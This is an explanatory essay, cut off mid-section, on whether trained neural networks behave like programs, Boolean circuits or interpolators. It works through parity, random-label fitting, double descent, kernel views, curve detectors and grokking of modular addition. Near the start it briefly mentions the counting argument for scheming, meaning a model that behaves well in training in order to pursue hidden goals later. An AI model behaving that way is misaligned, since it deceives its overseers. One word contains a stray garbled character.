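# Are deep learning systems better described as circuits and interpolation or as programs?

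## What it means to call a network a program, a circuit or an interpolator

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The transformer, the design behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also has attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Each component adds its output to a running total, and later components read from that total.

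The weights start out random, and a procedure called gradient descent, rather than a programmer, adjusts them. It runs the network on training examples, measures the error, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this, often millions of times. Engineers choose the layers, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not choose the solution. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

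Some researchers describe a trained network as a program because they find algorithms in its weights, compact methods that also work on inputs outside the training data. Others describe it as a circuit, in which simple detectors feed more complicated ones. In an older view, the network is an interpolator, a curve fitter that answers a new question by blending the answers to similar old ones.

The choice of description matters because some arguments about AI risk treat a trained network as a program picked from the space of all programs. The counting argument for scheming (behaving well in training in order to pursue other goals later), for example, infers that deception is likely from the number of scheming programs that would do well in training. If training produces something else, counting programs is the wrong basis for these arguments, and their conclusions need premises that fit real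 networks.

### One small task, described four ways

"Program", "circuit" and "interpolator" can all be used loosely, so it helps to define them using a task small enough to work by hand, such as computing the parity of 8 bits. Given a string of eight 0s and 1s, the task is to return 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For example, 10110010 contains four 1s, so its parity is 0.

A program is a single finite set of instructions that gives an answer for inputs of any length. A program for parity needs only one loop. It sets the answer to 0, reads the bits one at a time, flips the answer whenever a bit is 1, and stops when the bits run out.

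A Boolean circuit is a fixed wiring of simple logic gates that handles inputs of one length only. In Arora and Barak's textbook *Computational Complexity* (2007), the gates are AND, OR and NOT, the wires never loop back, and the last gate gives the output. Four such gates make an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. A circuit can compute the parity of 8 bits by feeding them in pairs into four XOR gates, whose outputs go into two more, whose outputs go into a last one. This circuit has 7 XOR gates in 3 layers, or 28 basic gates, and no input for a ninth bit.

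Computer scientists call a computation uniform if one method handles inputs of every length, and non-uniform if each length has its own device. Arora and Barak prove that any program that runs in a reasonable time unrolls into a series of circuits of reasonable size, one per length. The converse is false. The circuits for different lengths need not be related, so a series of circuits can solve some problems that no program can. Arora and Barak's example uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops running. The cases of the problem are numbered, and an input of n 1s stands for case n. The right circuit for length n is then either a tree of AND gates or a circuit that always outputs 0, depending on whether the program in case n halts. Both kinds of circuit are small, but no procedure can determine which one is right for every length.

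A lookup table consists of stored answers, one for each input, with no rule connecting them. For 8-bit parity it has 256 entries.

Researchers who study the insides of trained networks use "circuit" in another sense, to mean a part of a network, with its connections, that accounts for a particular behaviour. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the idea for image classifiers, where a circuit was a set of features (patterns of activity that track something recognisable, such as a curve or a wheel) and the weighted connections between them. Barez and colleagues' definition also allows the nodes to be whole components, such as attention heads. The units of a network circuit pass along real numbers, not just 0 and 1, and the researcher decides where the circuit ends. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the circuit a researcher finds depends on how they divide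 the network into parts, which parts they interfere with and how they score the match. Two teams could therefore extract different circuits for the same behaviour without either making a mistake.

Calling a mechanism a circuit also doesn't settle whether it is uniform, that is, whether the same mechanism works for inputs of any length. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, so a network circuit inside it may behave like the body of a loop, or it may work only for the lengths that appeared in training. Olah and colleagues wrote that one can "read meaningful algorithms off of the weights" in the same essay that reported circuits computing AND, OR and XOR over visual features.

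### Interpolation has three meanings

"Interpolation" causes more confusion than the other terms, because people use it for three different properties and sometimes argue from one to another.

Statisticians often use "interpolating" as *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) does, for a method whose predictions match every training label exactly. The parity loop, the XOR tree and the full table all interpolate in this sense. We cannot infer from zero training error how a network will treat an input it has not seen.

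In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) define interpolation geometrically. A model interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data, meaning that some weighted average of training inputs equals it. In high dimensions this almost never happens. If points are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball, the training set must exceed roughly 2^(d/2)/d points before a new one is likely to land inside the hull, which is about eleven trillion points for d = 100. They conclude that working models extrapolate nearly all the time, and do it well.

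Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, answered that most test inputs do lie inside the hull in a network's last hidden layer. But he also found that hull membership was the wrong measure, because closeness to the training data had more to do with accuracy. Parity is further evidence against using hull membership. Each 8-bit string is a corner of an eight-dimensional cube, and no corner is an average of other corners, so every held-out string is "extrapolation", both for the loop, which gets it right, and for methods that get it wrong.

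From here on, unless the text says otherwise, "interpolation" means smooth local averaging, which answers a new input by a smooth fit through known examples. This is the meaning that bears on how networks generalise. The simplest form of such averaging is the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the closest training example.

The nearest-neighbour rule fails on parity. If the rule is trained on 255 of the strings and 10110010 is held out, the closest neighbours of 10110010 are the eight strings that differ from it in one bit. Each of these has three or five 1s, so the rule gives 1, but the correct answer is 0. The same thing happens whichever string is held out.

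The rule still gives the wrong answer if it averages the labels of all the training strings, giving a string k bits away weight γ^k, with γ between 0 and 1. A larger γ makes the average wider and gives more weight to the 28 strings two bits away, which have the right parity. But if each right label counts as +1 and each wrong label as −1, the weighted total is (1 − γ)^8 − 1, which is negative for every such γ.

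Letting a learner choose how much weight to give each example helps less than one might hope. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, studied fits that add up bell-shaped bumps (Gaussians), each centred on a possible input. To get d-bit parity right on every string, such a fit needs at least 2^(d−1) bumps, which is 128 for 8 bits. Yet parity takes only a few lines of C. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over another that fits the training data equally well. Bengio and colleagues contrasted a preference for smooth functions, which makes parity hopeless to learn, with a preference for functions that are short to write down, which makes it easy.

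Kernel methods predict by adding up weighted similarities to the training examples. *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (2025) considers all the parity functions on d bits, including those that ignore some of the bits, and shows that a kernel method must see nearly all 2^d strings to guarantee a low error on every one of these functions. With 8 bits and a permitted mean squared error of 0.1, it must see 231 of the 256 strings. A learner that already assumed the answer was the parity of some subset of the bits could find the subset by asking for the labels of the eight strings that contain a single 1.

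This difficulty affects some neural networks as well as older statistical methods. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) extends it to every kernel that is unaffected by rotating the inputs, including the kernel theorists use to describe very wide, fully connected neural networks. In the limit of infinite width, smooth fitting is an exact mathematical description of some networks.

Parity, however, is close to the worst case for averaging, because flipping one bit always changes the answer, whereas changing one pixel almost never turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog. The failure also depends on the space in which the learner measures distance. Bengio and colleagues point out that nine bumps are enough for 8 bits if the bumps can be centred anywhere, not only on the strings. A network could also count the 1s first and then copy the answer from the training string with the nearest count.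 It would get 10110010 right, because 69 other strings have the same count and all have even parity. It would get only 00000000 and 11111111 wrong when they were held out, because no other string shares their counts. Such a network would use a circuit to build a feature and interpolation to get the answer from it, so each description would be true of a different stage.

### What each description predicts

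The descriptions earn their keep by predicting different behaviour. For 8-bit parity the predictions are exact:

| Description | A ninth bit | Errors on 8-bit strings | Size for n bits | Effect of removing one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program (the loop) | Still correct | None, unless a step is faulty | Constant | Without the flip step, 128 strings go wrong |
| Boolean circuit (the XOR tree) | No place for it | None, unless a gate is faulty | n − 1 XOR gates | With any one XOR gate stuck at 0, 128 strings go wrong |
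| Lookup table | No entry for it | Only where an entry is missing | 2^n entries | With one entry gone, one string is left without an answer |
| Nearest neighbour | No stored example of that length | Nearly every held-out string | One entry per stored example | With one example gone, that string goes wrong |

Testing a network on longer inputs measures length generalisation, which is the ability to stay correct on inputs longer than any seen in training. Researchers can run this test on a transformer because it accepts longer inputs. If wiring for 8 bits ignored a ninth, it would be right only when that bit was 0, which is half the time and no better than guessing. Success far beyond the training lengths is strong evidence for a uniform method. Failure is weaker evidence against one, since a network might have the right steps and still mishandle text positions that never appeared in training.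 The test can't be used where every input has the same size, as with many image classifiers.

The pattern of a system's errors is informative, as well as their number. A faulty step in a program or a circuit produces mistakes that a condition can describe. If a gate in the first layer of the XOR tree computes OR by mistake, the output is wrong on exactly the 64 strings in which both of its bits are 1. Missing table entries produce no pattern, and guessing at them gives 50% accuracy, which is chance. An interpolator's errors depend on which training examples are nearby. If a random half of the strings are in the training set, the nearest-neighbour rule gets a held-out string right only when all eight of its closest neighbours are missing too, which happens about one time in 256, far below chance.

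Large networks may well also learn heuristics, partial rules that are each right on some inputs and together contribute to an answer. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024), a leading researcher in the field, expects models to learn "an enormous stack of heuristics" alongside mechanisms that people can follow. A network that relied on heuristics would do well where several agreed and badly where they conflicted or none applied.

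Compressibility concerns how short a full description of the solution could be. The parity loop stays the same length when the input grows to 100 bits, while the circuit needs 99 XOR gates and the table needs about 10^30 entries. Parity is unusually compressible. There are 2^256 possible functions from 8 bits to one, and a counting argument shows that fewer than one in a thousand of them has a description even ten bits shorter than its table. A compact solution found inside a network is therefore evidence about the task as well as about training, because most conceivable tasks have none. The number of weights is a poor guide to compressibility, because a network with a million weights might compute parity with a handful of them.

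Ablation means removing or replacing part of a network to see how its output changes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares it to lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. If many inputs share one mechanism, damaging it should worsen the output for all of them, whereas if the network stores its answers separately, the damage should affect only some inputs. A set of overlapping heuristics should lose accuracy gradually.

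The result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing part. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the network. In the XOR tree, for example, a gate stuck at 0 always outputs "even", which has no effect on strings for which "even" was correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* adds that a zero can push the network into a state it would never otherwise enter, and the damage may then have little to do with what the part normally does. Alternatives include the part's average output over many inputs (mean ablation) and its output on some other input (resampling ablation). Resampling avoids these abnormal states but requires a suitable second input for each input tested.

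A good ablation study works in both directions. Nanda describes removing the parts a proposed algorithm needs, which should wreck performance, and then removing everything else, which should do little harm. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does the same with mean ablation. It also reports that even part of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, was much harder to pass, so passing the ordinary test doesn't show that the explanation is complete. No ablation can tell a loop from an XOR tree, because both break in the same way, so distinguishing them requires testing on longer inputs.

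### Why the labels overlap

Someone could object that the question is confused because a network is all three, and the objection has some merit. Any fixed network running on a digital computer with inputs of a fixed size is a very large Boolean circuit. It is also a program, because ordinary code carries out each forward pass (one run from input to output). A table can be a circuit too. By Arora and Barak's bound, about 2,000 gates are enough for any table on 8 bits. Even the nearest-neighbour rule is a few lines of code with a set of stored examples.

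But these facts hold even for untrained networks. The dispute is over what training puts into the weights, particularly how much of a network's success comes from applying the same steps to many inputs and how much comes from memorizing training examples or interpolating between nearby ones.

Zach Furman, who has argued that deep learning works by finding simple programs, defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that took in the whole input could be a lookup table. By this definition, the XOR tree is a program, and so is a car detector that a network builds from detectors for wheels and windows. The definition removes part of the disagreement, because anyone who uses "circuit" to mean parts that feed other parts already agrees with him.

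The definition is too broad in two ways. First, it needs a limit on size, because those 2,000 gates are also simple pieces with few inputs, and they can hold a table with no pattern. Second, Furman treats Boolean circuits as equal in power to the general models of computation. This is harmless for inputs of a single length but false across lengths, as the halting example shows, unless one procedure generates the circuits for every length. Arora and Barak prove that with this requirement, and with a reasonable limit on the procedure's running time, circuits and efficient programs solve exactly the same problems.

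Only the dispute over uniformity would remain after a change of vocabulary. Furman counts both the loop and the XOR tree as programs. Both are compact and give the same output on all 256 8-bit strings, but only the loop can process a ninth bit. A transformer trained only on 8-bit strings could implement either one in its weights and score perfectly on all 256.

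## Image classifiers that fit every training point and still generalise

A perfect score on the training data doesn't show how a network gets its answers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this with image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and replaced every training label with a random one. A ship might now be labelled "frog", and nothing in the picture would help a network guess that label.

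A version of the Inception network with 1.6 million weights learned random labels for all 50,000 training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels, it also reached 100% in training, but it got 85.75% of the test images right. Fitting the random labels required no change to the settings and only modestly more training time. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

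These results undercut the usual explanations of why networks generalise. Classical theory relied on limits to what a learner could fit. If a family of models can't match random labels, a good score on real labels probably reflects a real pattern. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility, is based on how well a family of models can match random labels of +1 and −1. For networks like these it would be near its maximum, which makes the guarantee based on it empty. The VC dimension, the largest number of points a family can label in every possible way, fails for the same reason. Uniform stability measures how much the result can change when one training example changes. It doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the run that generalised from the run that didn't.

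Zhang and colleagues also tested regularisers, which are additions to training that discourage overfitting. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights together raised test accuracy on the true labels by only about three points, to 89.05%, so most of the network's success had some other source.

The experiment also shows that the network was large enough to store its training set, so we can't argue that a lack of room forced it to find a rule behind the data. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For CIFAR10 that is about 103,000 weights, and the Inception network had 16 times as many.

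However, a network with room for a lookup table need not use one. A lookup table would have scored 10% on new images, whereas the network scored 86%. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the network still fitted all of them, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The same weights must have held both a usable pattern and many memorised exceptions. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training first on random labels, which a network can only memorise, can help it learn real labels on fresh images, though it can also hurt when the later layers become too specialised.

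### Why fitting noise can do little harm

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a model becomes more flexible, a pattern called double descent. Textbooks had taught that the curve is U-shaped, with error falling while the model is too simple for the data and rising once it starts to fit noise. In one experiment, they gave a two-layer network random, fixed weights in its first layer, trained only the second, and varied the number of first-layer units, or features. At 10,000 features, the네twork could just fit its 10,000 training images of handwritten digits but could not classify new ones. With more features, the test error fell again and ended up lower than the bottom of the U.

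The peak arises because, when there are only just enough features to fit the data, only one setting of the trained weights does so, even if the resulting function bends wildly between the points. With more features, many settings fit exactly, and the procedure picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to give a smoother function. Belkin and colleagues illustrated this with ten data points on a line. The overall size of the fitted weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000, and the second curve looked much smoother.

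*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows the same effect in polynomials fitted to noisy data. With the usual scaling of the polynomials, gradient descent fits as much of the data as possible with low powers, which capture the broad shape, and uses high powers sparingly to absorb the remaining noise.

Double descent also appears in ordinary neural networks, but the threshold is harder to locate. Belkin and colleagues found it near 40,000 weights for a network trained on 4,000 digits, or one weight for each combination of example and class. At that ratio, a network trained on ImageNet would need about a billion weights, and they suggested that the old U-shaped curve might still describe many ImageNet classifiers. The threshold appears to be much lower if the network only has to get the labels right, because Inception reached 95.20% in Zhang and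 colleagues' experiment with far fewer than a billion weights.

A nearest-neighbour scheme shows more directly how a method can reproduce a wrong label at its training point yet be unaffected by it almost everywhere else. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin and colleagues analysed a rule that classifies a new input by a weighted vote of the k nearest training examples. An example's weight, which is 1/distance in one version, grows without limit as the input approaches it.

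Suppose a classifier weights each training image's label by the inverse of its distance from a new image. Nine correctly labelled images lie at distance 1, and a mislabelled one lies closer, at distance r. The nine have a combined weight of 9, and the mislabelled image has a weight of 1/r. At r = 0.5 that is 2 out of a total of 11, so the classifier returns the correct label, although the plain nearest-neighbour rule would return the wrong one. The classifier returns the wrong label only if r is below 1/9. At r = 0 the weight is infinite, so the classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones, and the training error is zero. A ball of radius 1/9 fills 1/729 of a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions, and about one part in 3.5 billion in ten dimensions.

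Belkin and colleagues proved that the error of such a rule approaches the lowest any method could achieve, if the underlying pattern is smooth enough and k grows suitably with the amount of data. The error of the plain nearest-neighbour rule can remain up to twice as high. But the pockets around bad labels never disappear, and if every region of the data has some label noise, then with enough examples there is a pocket close to every possible input. Belkin and colleagues proposed this as an explanation of adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies after a change too small for a person to notice.

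So a pure interpolator can do what seemed strange in Zhang and colleagues' networks. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) shows that a Gaussian process, a kernel method that fits smooth functions, can match every CIFAR10 training label even when some are wrong. Its accuracy on new images is reasonable and declines steadily as the number of wrong labels grows, as in the networks. Wilson also traces double descent back to at least 1989. These findings are good evidence that fitting noise is not unique to deep learning. They are much weaker evidence that networks work as Gaussian processes do, since different mechanisms can react to noise in the same way, and Wilson himself lists learning internal representations among the things that set deep networks apart.

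Researchers still disagree about whether the puzzle is solved. Wilson points to bounds that depend on the trained solution rather than on everything the network could have fitted. One guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a CIFAR10 classifier with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6%. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that explanations based on a preference for simple fits are still incomplete, because they assume that such fits generalise. Both positions are partly right, since a bound computed after training can certify a solution without explaining why gradient descent found it.

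### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, base a general account of brains and artificial networks on interpolation. They compare learning to evolution, which fits organisms to their surroundings without understanding the principles involved. On their view, a network with enough weights and enough varied examples can fit its data directly, without needing to discover the rules that generated it.

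Their basic illustration is a set of points on a parabola. Someone who works out the formula can predict points far outside the observed range, in what they call the extrapolation zone. A flexible curve fitter will fail there but do well in the interpolation zone, where it has plenty of examples. Scientists who run small, controlled experiments need the formula. A network trained on millions of natural examples may hardly ever leave the interpolation zone, so it can perform as if it had the formula.

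Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 22 layers and 140 million weights. It turns an image of 145,200 numbers into a list of 128. Training moves the lists for pictures of the same person closer together and keeps those for different people apart. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, FaceNet could recognise people who weren't in its training data, and it scored between 95% and 99% on common benchmarks. They predicted that the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if its training set left them out, and that training on only 20 people would produce a narrow, overfitted model. One would expect these failures from an interpolator, because they depend on where the examples are missing.

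Two photographs of one person in different light can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two people in the same light. Averaging over nearby images would therefore work badly on raw pixels. It works on FaceNet's 128 numbers only because the earlier layers have already removed much of the variation in lighting and pose. Hasson and colleagues say that this structure comes from the world through the training data. That may be right, but their explanation leaves out what the layers compute. They also extended the account to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but accepted that direct fit still fell short on some high-level thinking.

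### Outside the hull, but still close

The interpolation zone is different from the convex hull of the training data, though the two are easily confused. If they were the same, direct fit would be a poor explanation of generalisation, because Balestriero and colleagues found that new images almost never lie inside the hull. For three standard image collections, they measured the share of test images inside the hull while using increasing portions of each image. The share fell exponentially and became negligible long before they reached the full image.

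Most test images still fall outside the hull when they are represented by a network's learned features instead of pixels, unless only a few features are used. ResNet18, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, represents each image by 512 numbers. With ten of these numbers chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull. With 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Bonnasse-Gahot's opposite result came from a space of few dimensions. The same problem arises even if the data lie along a single curved line, because the chance of falling inside the hull depends on how many dimensions the line winds through.

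This refutes the idea that classifiers succeed because new inputs are weighted averages of old ones. It has no bearing on interpolation in the sense of zero training error, which Balestriero and colleagues explicitly set aside. It doesn't refute smooth local averaging either. If 360 training points are spaced one degree apart around a circle, any new point on the circle lies outside their hull, because the hull is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners. But the new point is at most half a degree from a training point, so a nearest-neighbour rule will do well if the labels change gradually. Image data may be similar. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant but limited in extent.

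### Are networks kernel machines?

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, makes what looks like the most sweeping case for interpolation. He derives this formula for a trained network's output y on a new input x:

y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b

Here K(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new input x and training example xᵢ, aᵢ is the coefficient for that example, and b is the output before training. A training step that corrects the output on xᵢ changes the network's weights, which also changes the output on x. The size of that second change depends on how far the two outputs respond to the same weights. The tangent kernel measures this by multiplying the two outputs' gradients (their sensitivities to each weight) entry by entry and adding up the products. Adding the effects of all the steps gives the formula, with K as the tangent kernel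 accumulated over the whole of training.

The theorem is exact only for infinitely small training steps, although Domingos argues that real steps are usually small enough. A larger problem is that, as he acknowledges, aᵢ and b depend on x, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine they are fixed. The similarity K isn't fixed in advance either, because it depends on the path the weights took, and therefore on the training labels. Domingos concludes that the result casts doubt on the view that deep networks discover new representations. But the formula would hold just as well for a network whose weights ended up as the XOR tree for parity, because K would include anything the network discovered. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether a network is a smooth fitter, a circuit or a program.

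A stronger claim is that the tangent kernel stays fixed during training, which would make the network an ordinary kernel method with a similarity measure set before training. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists what the proof requires: hidden layers of infinite width, special scaling of the weights, infinitely small steps, unlimited training time, and weights that barely move from their starting values. Theorists call this the lazy regime.

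A network with four weights is enough to show what difference the last condition makes. Let its output be a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂, and let the correct answer always be x₁, so that it has to learn to ignore x₂. For two inputs x and x′, the tangent kernel is

(a₁² + b₁²)x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + b₂²)x₂x₂′

Suppose all four weights start at 0.1, which makes both coefficients 0.02. Given enough varied examples, training raises a₁ and b₁ to about 1. The first coefficient is then about 2, while the second is still no more than 0.02. Two inputs now count as similar mainly if they agree on x₁.

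If all four weights instead start at 10 and we count only the change in output since the start, the product a₁b₁ has to rise from 100 to 101, so a₁ and b₁ move only from 10 to about 10.05. The coefficients end at 202 and 200. This lazy network also computes the right answer, but it hasn't learned a feature as the first network did, because x₁ and x₂ still count almost equally when it compares inputs.

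Recent work mostly places practical networks outside the lazy regime. Lavie and colleagues say that they often operate far from the lazy limit, and that adapting the internal representation can greatly reduce the data needed when the initial kernel suits the task badly. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) says that realistic models are usually outside the lazy regime, including the ones it studies. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that, with a frozen kernel, nothing that happens inside the network affects what it learns, and concludes, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." However, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that one can define features that evolve even in the lazy regime, although it accepts that when a network has only one hidden layer, that layer stays random and fixed there.

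### A curve detector in InceptionV1

The most concrete evidence of learned features comes from the weights of an image classifier. Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, an earlier relative of Zhang and colleagues' networks, and found families of hidden units with an orderly structure. They could explain how some of these units worked. If training had barely moved the weights, the units' connections would still have been essentially random.

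Their clearest case is a group of curve detectors in an early layer, which respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. According to the companion article *Curve Detectors*, there are ten of them. Each responds most strongly to curves in one orientation and less as the curve turns away from it, and together they cover all orientations. Their responses don't depend on colour, brightness or texture.

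A curve detector gets most of its input from simpler line detectors and early curve detectors. Each early detector connects to it through a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each position in a small patch of the image. When the two detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, and the weights around the arc are small and negative or zero. When they respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative. The later detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up to make a longer one.

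A simplified grid shows why the negative weights matter. It has a weight of 1 at five positions along the arc and −0.25 at the other twenty. Curve pieces at only the five arc positions give a total of 5. Curve pieces at all 25 positions give 5 − 5 = 0, so a texture full of little curves has no effect on the unit. In InceptionV1, the grids for detectors of other orientations look like rotated versions of the same pattern.

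It is easy to read a false explanation into a grid of weights, so explanations need to be tested. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite the units as much as possible, the images contained curves. The units also responded to drawn curves in the expected orientations. As natural images that excited one detector were rotated, its response gradually faded and the next detector in the family began to respond. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set a network's weights by hand, using only their understanding of the mechanism. Its curve detectors responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that they had identified the main mechanism, though Olah and colleagues mention many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

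The curve detector is a network circuit whose 5 × 5 weights apply at every position in the image, so it doesn't need a separate example of a curve in each place. But that reuse comes from the network's design, and training only had to find the weights. The unit's response also varies smoothly with orientation, as interpolation requires, so a later stage could estimate a curve's angle by blending the responses of neighbouring detectors. InceptionV1 may well average over similar images in the end, but it first had to build the features it uses to do so.

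Later layers combine features in more complicated ways. One unit detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The network also has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later units respond to either one. Olah and colleagues were surprised that gradient descent found this arrangement, because a unit that responded to any jumble of fur, eyes and snout would have been simpler.

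Much of the network is harder to read. The layer after the car detector spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Another unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If two connected units each have five unrelated meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can interpret it on its own. Olah and colleagues called their general claims about networks speculative, and their evidence that the same circuits appear in other networks was anecdotal.

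Researchers have since returned to InceptionV1 with sparse autoencoders, which re-describe a layer's activity using a larger set of features, only a few of them active at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to the early layers and found it promising for understanding the network. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found features spread across more than one layer, which a study of single units would probably miss. It says there is "still more work to be done" on understanding the network at a larger scale, and proposes automated analysis and a way to view all the features at once. Without such an overview, it is hard to tell what share of InceptionV1's answers the known circuits explain.

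## Modular addition: from stored answers to a trigonometric method

Modular addition is simple enough that researchers have explained nearly everything a trained network does to perform it. Adding two numbers modulo P means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. A clock does this with P = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. For P = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and a lookup table could hold every answer.

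In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, so the network had to learn how the symbols were related from the equations alone. In the best-known run, the network trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all its training questions right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on new ones. Power and colleagues called this late improvement grokking.

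Averaging over similar training questions would fail on modular addition, as it did on parity, because changing one number always changes the sum. A network that gets new questions right must have found a better way to represent the numbers.

### Numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what that representation was. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113, which is about 3,800 pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100%. From the weights, they reconstructed the following method, in which w stands for 2πk/P:

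1. The network places each number on a circle. Number a gets the angle wa, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. The whole number k is called the frequency, and it sets how many times the numbers 0 to P − 1 wrap around the circle.
2. It combines the two angles by multiplication, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which it gets from cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The right answer scores 1, the maximum.
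4. It adds up the scores from a few frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

A full turn of the circle leads back to the start, so the network does not have to compute a remainder. Attention heads can do some of the multiplying, because each head scales the information it carries by an attention weight, and both the information and the weight depend on the input.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22 and a sine of 0.97. These belong to the angle 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The scores are then:

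| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but only by a margin of 0.38. The second frequency increases the margin to 1.60, because the answers that are close to the right one on one circle are further away on the other. Adding k = 3 would give the right answer a total of 3 and every other answer −0.5.

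With a larger modulus, a single frequency scores the correct answer only slightly higher than the best wrong one. Nanda and colleagues' network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, but k = 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990.

### Ablations and the three phases of training

The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores (113 for each pair). Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a formula that uses a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those units with their formulas, the loss (the error measure that training reduces) rose by only 3%.

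The output depends on the hidden units mainly through ten patterns of activity, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. In ablation tests, keeping only these patterns halved the loss, while removing them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Such a complete failure suggests that the answers depend on one shared mechanism rather than being stored separately. Four more runs from different random starting weights gave the same result, though each used its own set of three or four frequencies.

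Knowing the method allowed them to track its growth during training. At each stage, they removed the five frequencies from the output and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. A network that had memorised those pairs should hardly suffer, whereas one that used the trigonometric method should fail. They found three phases:

- **Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The network fitted the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
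- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** The network came to depend on the five frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised, but its loss on new pairs stayed high.
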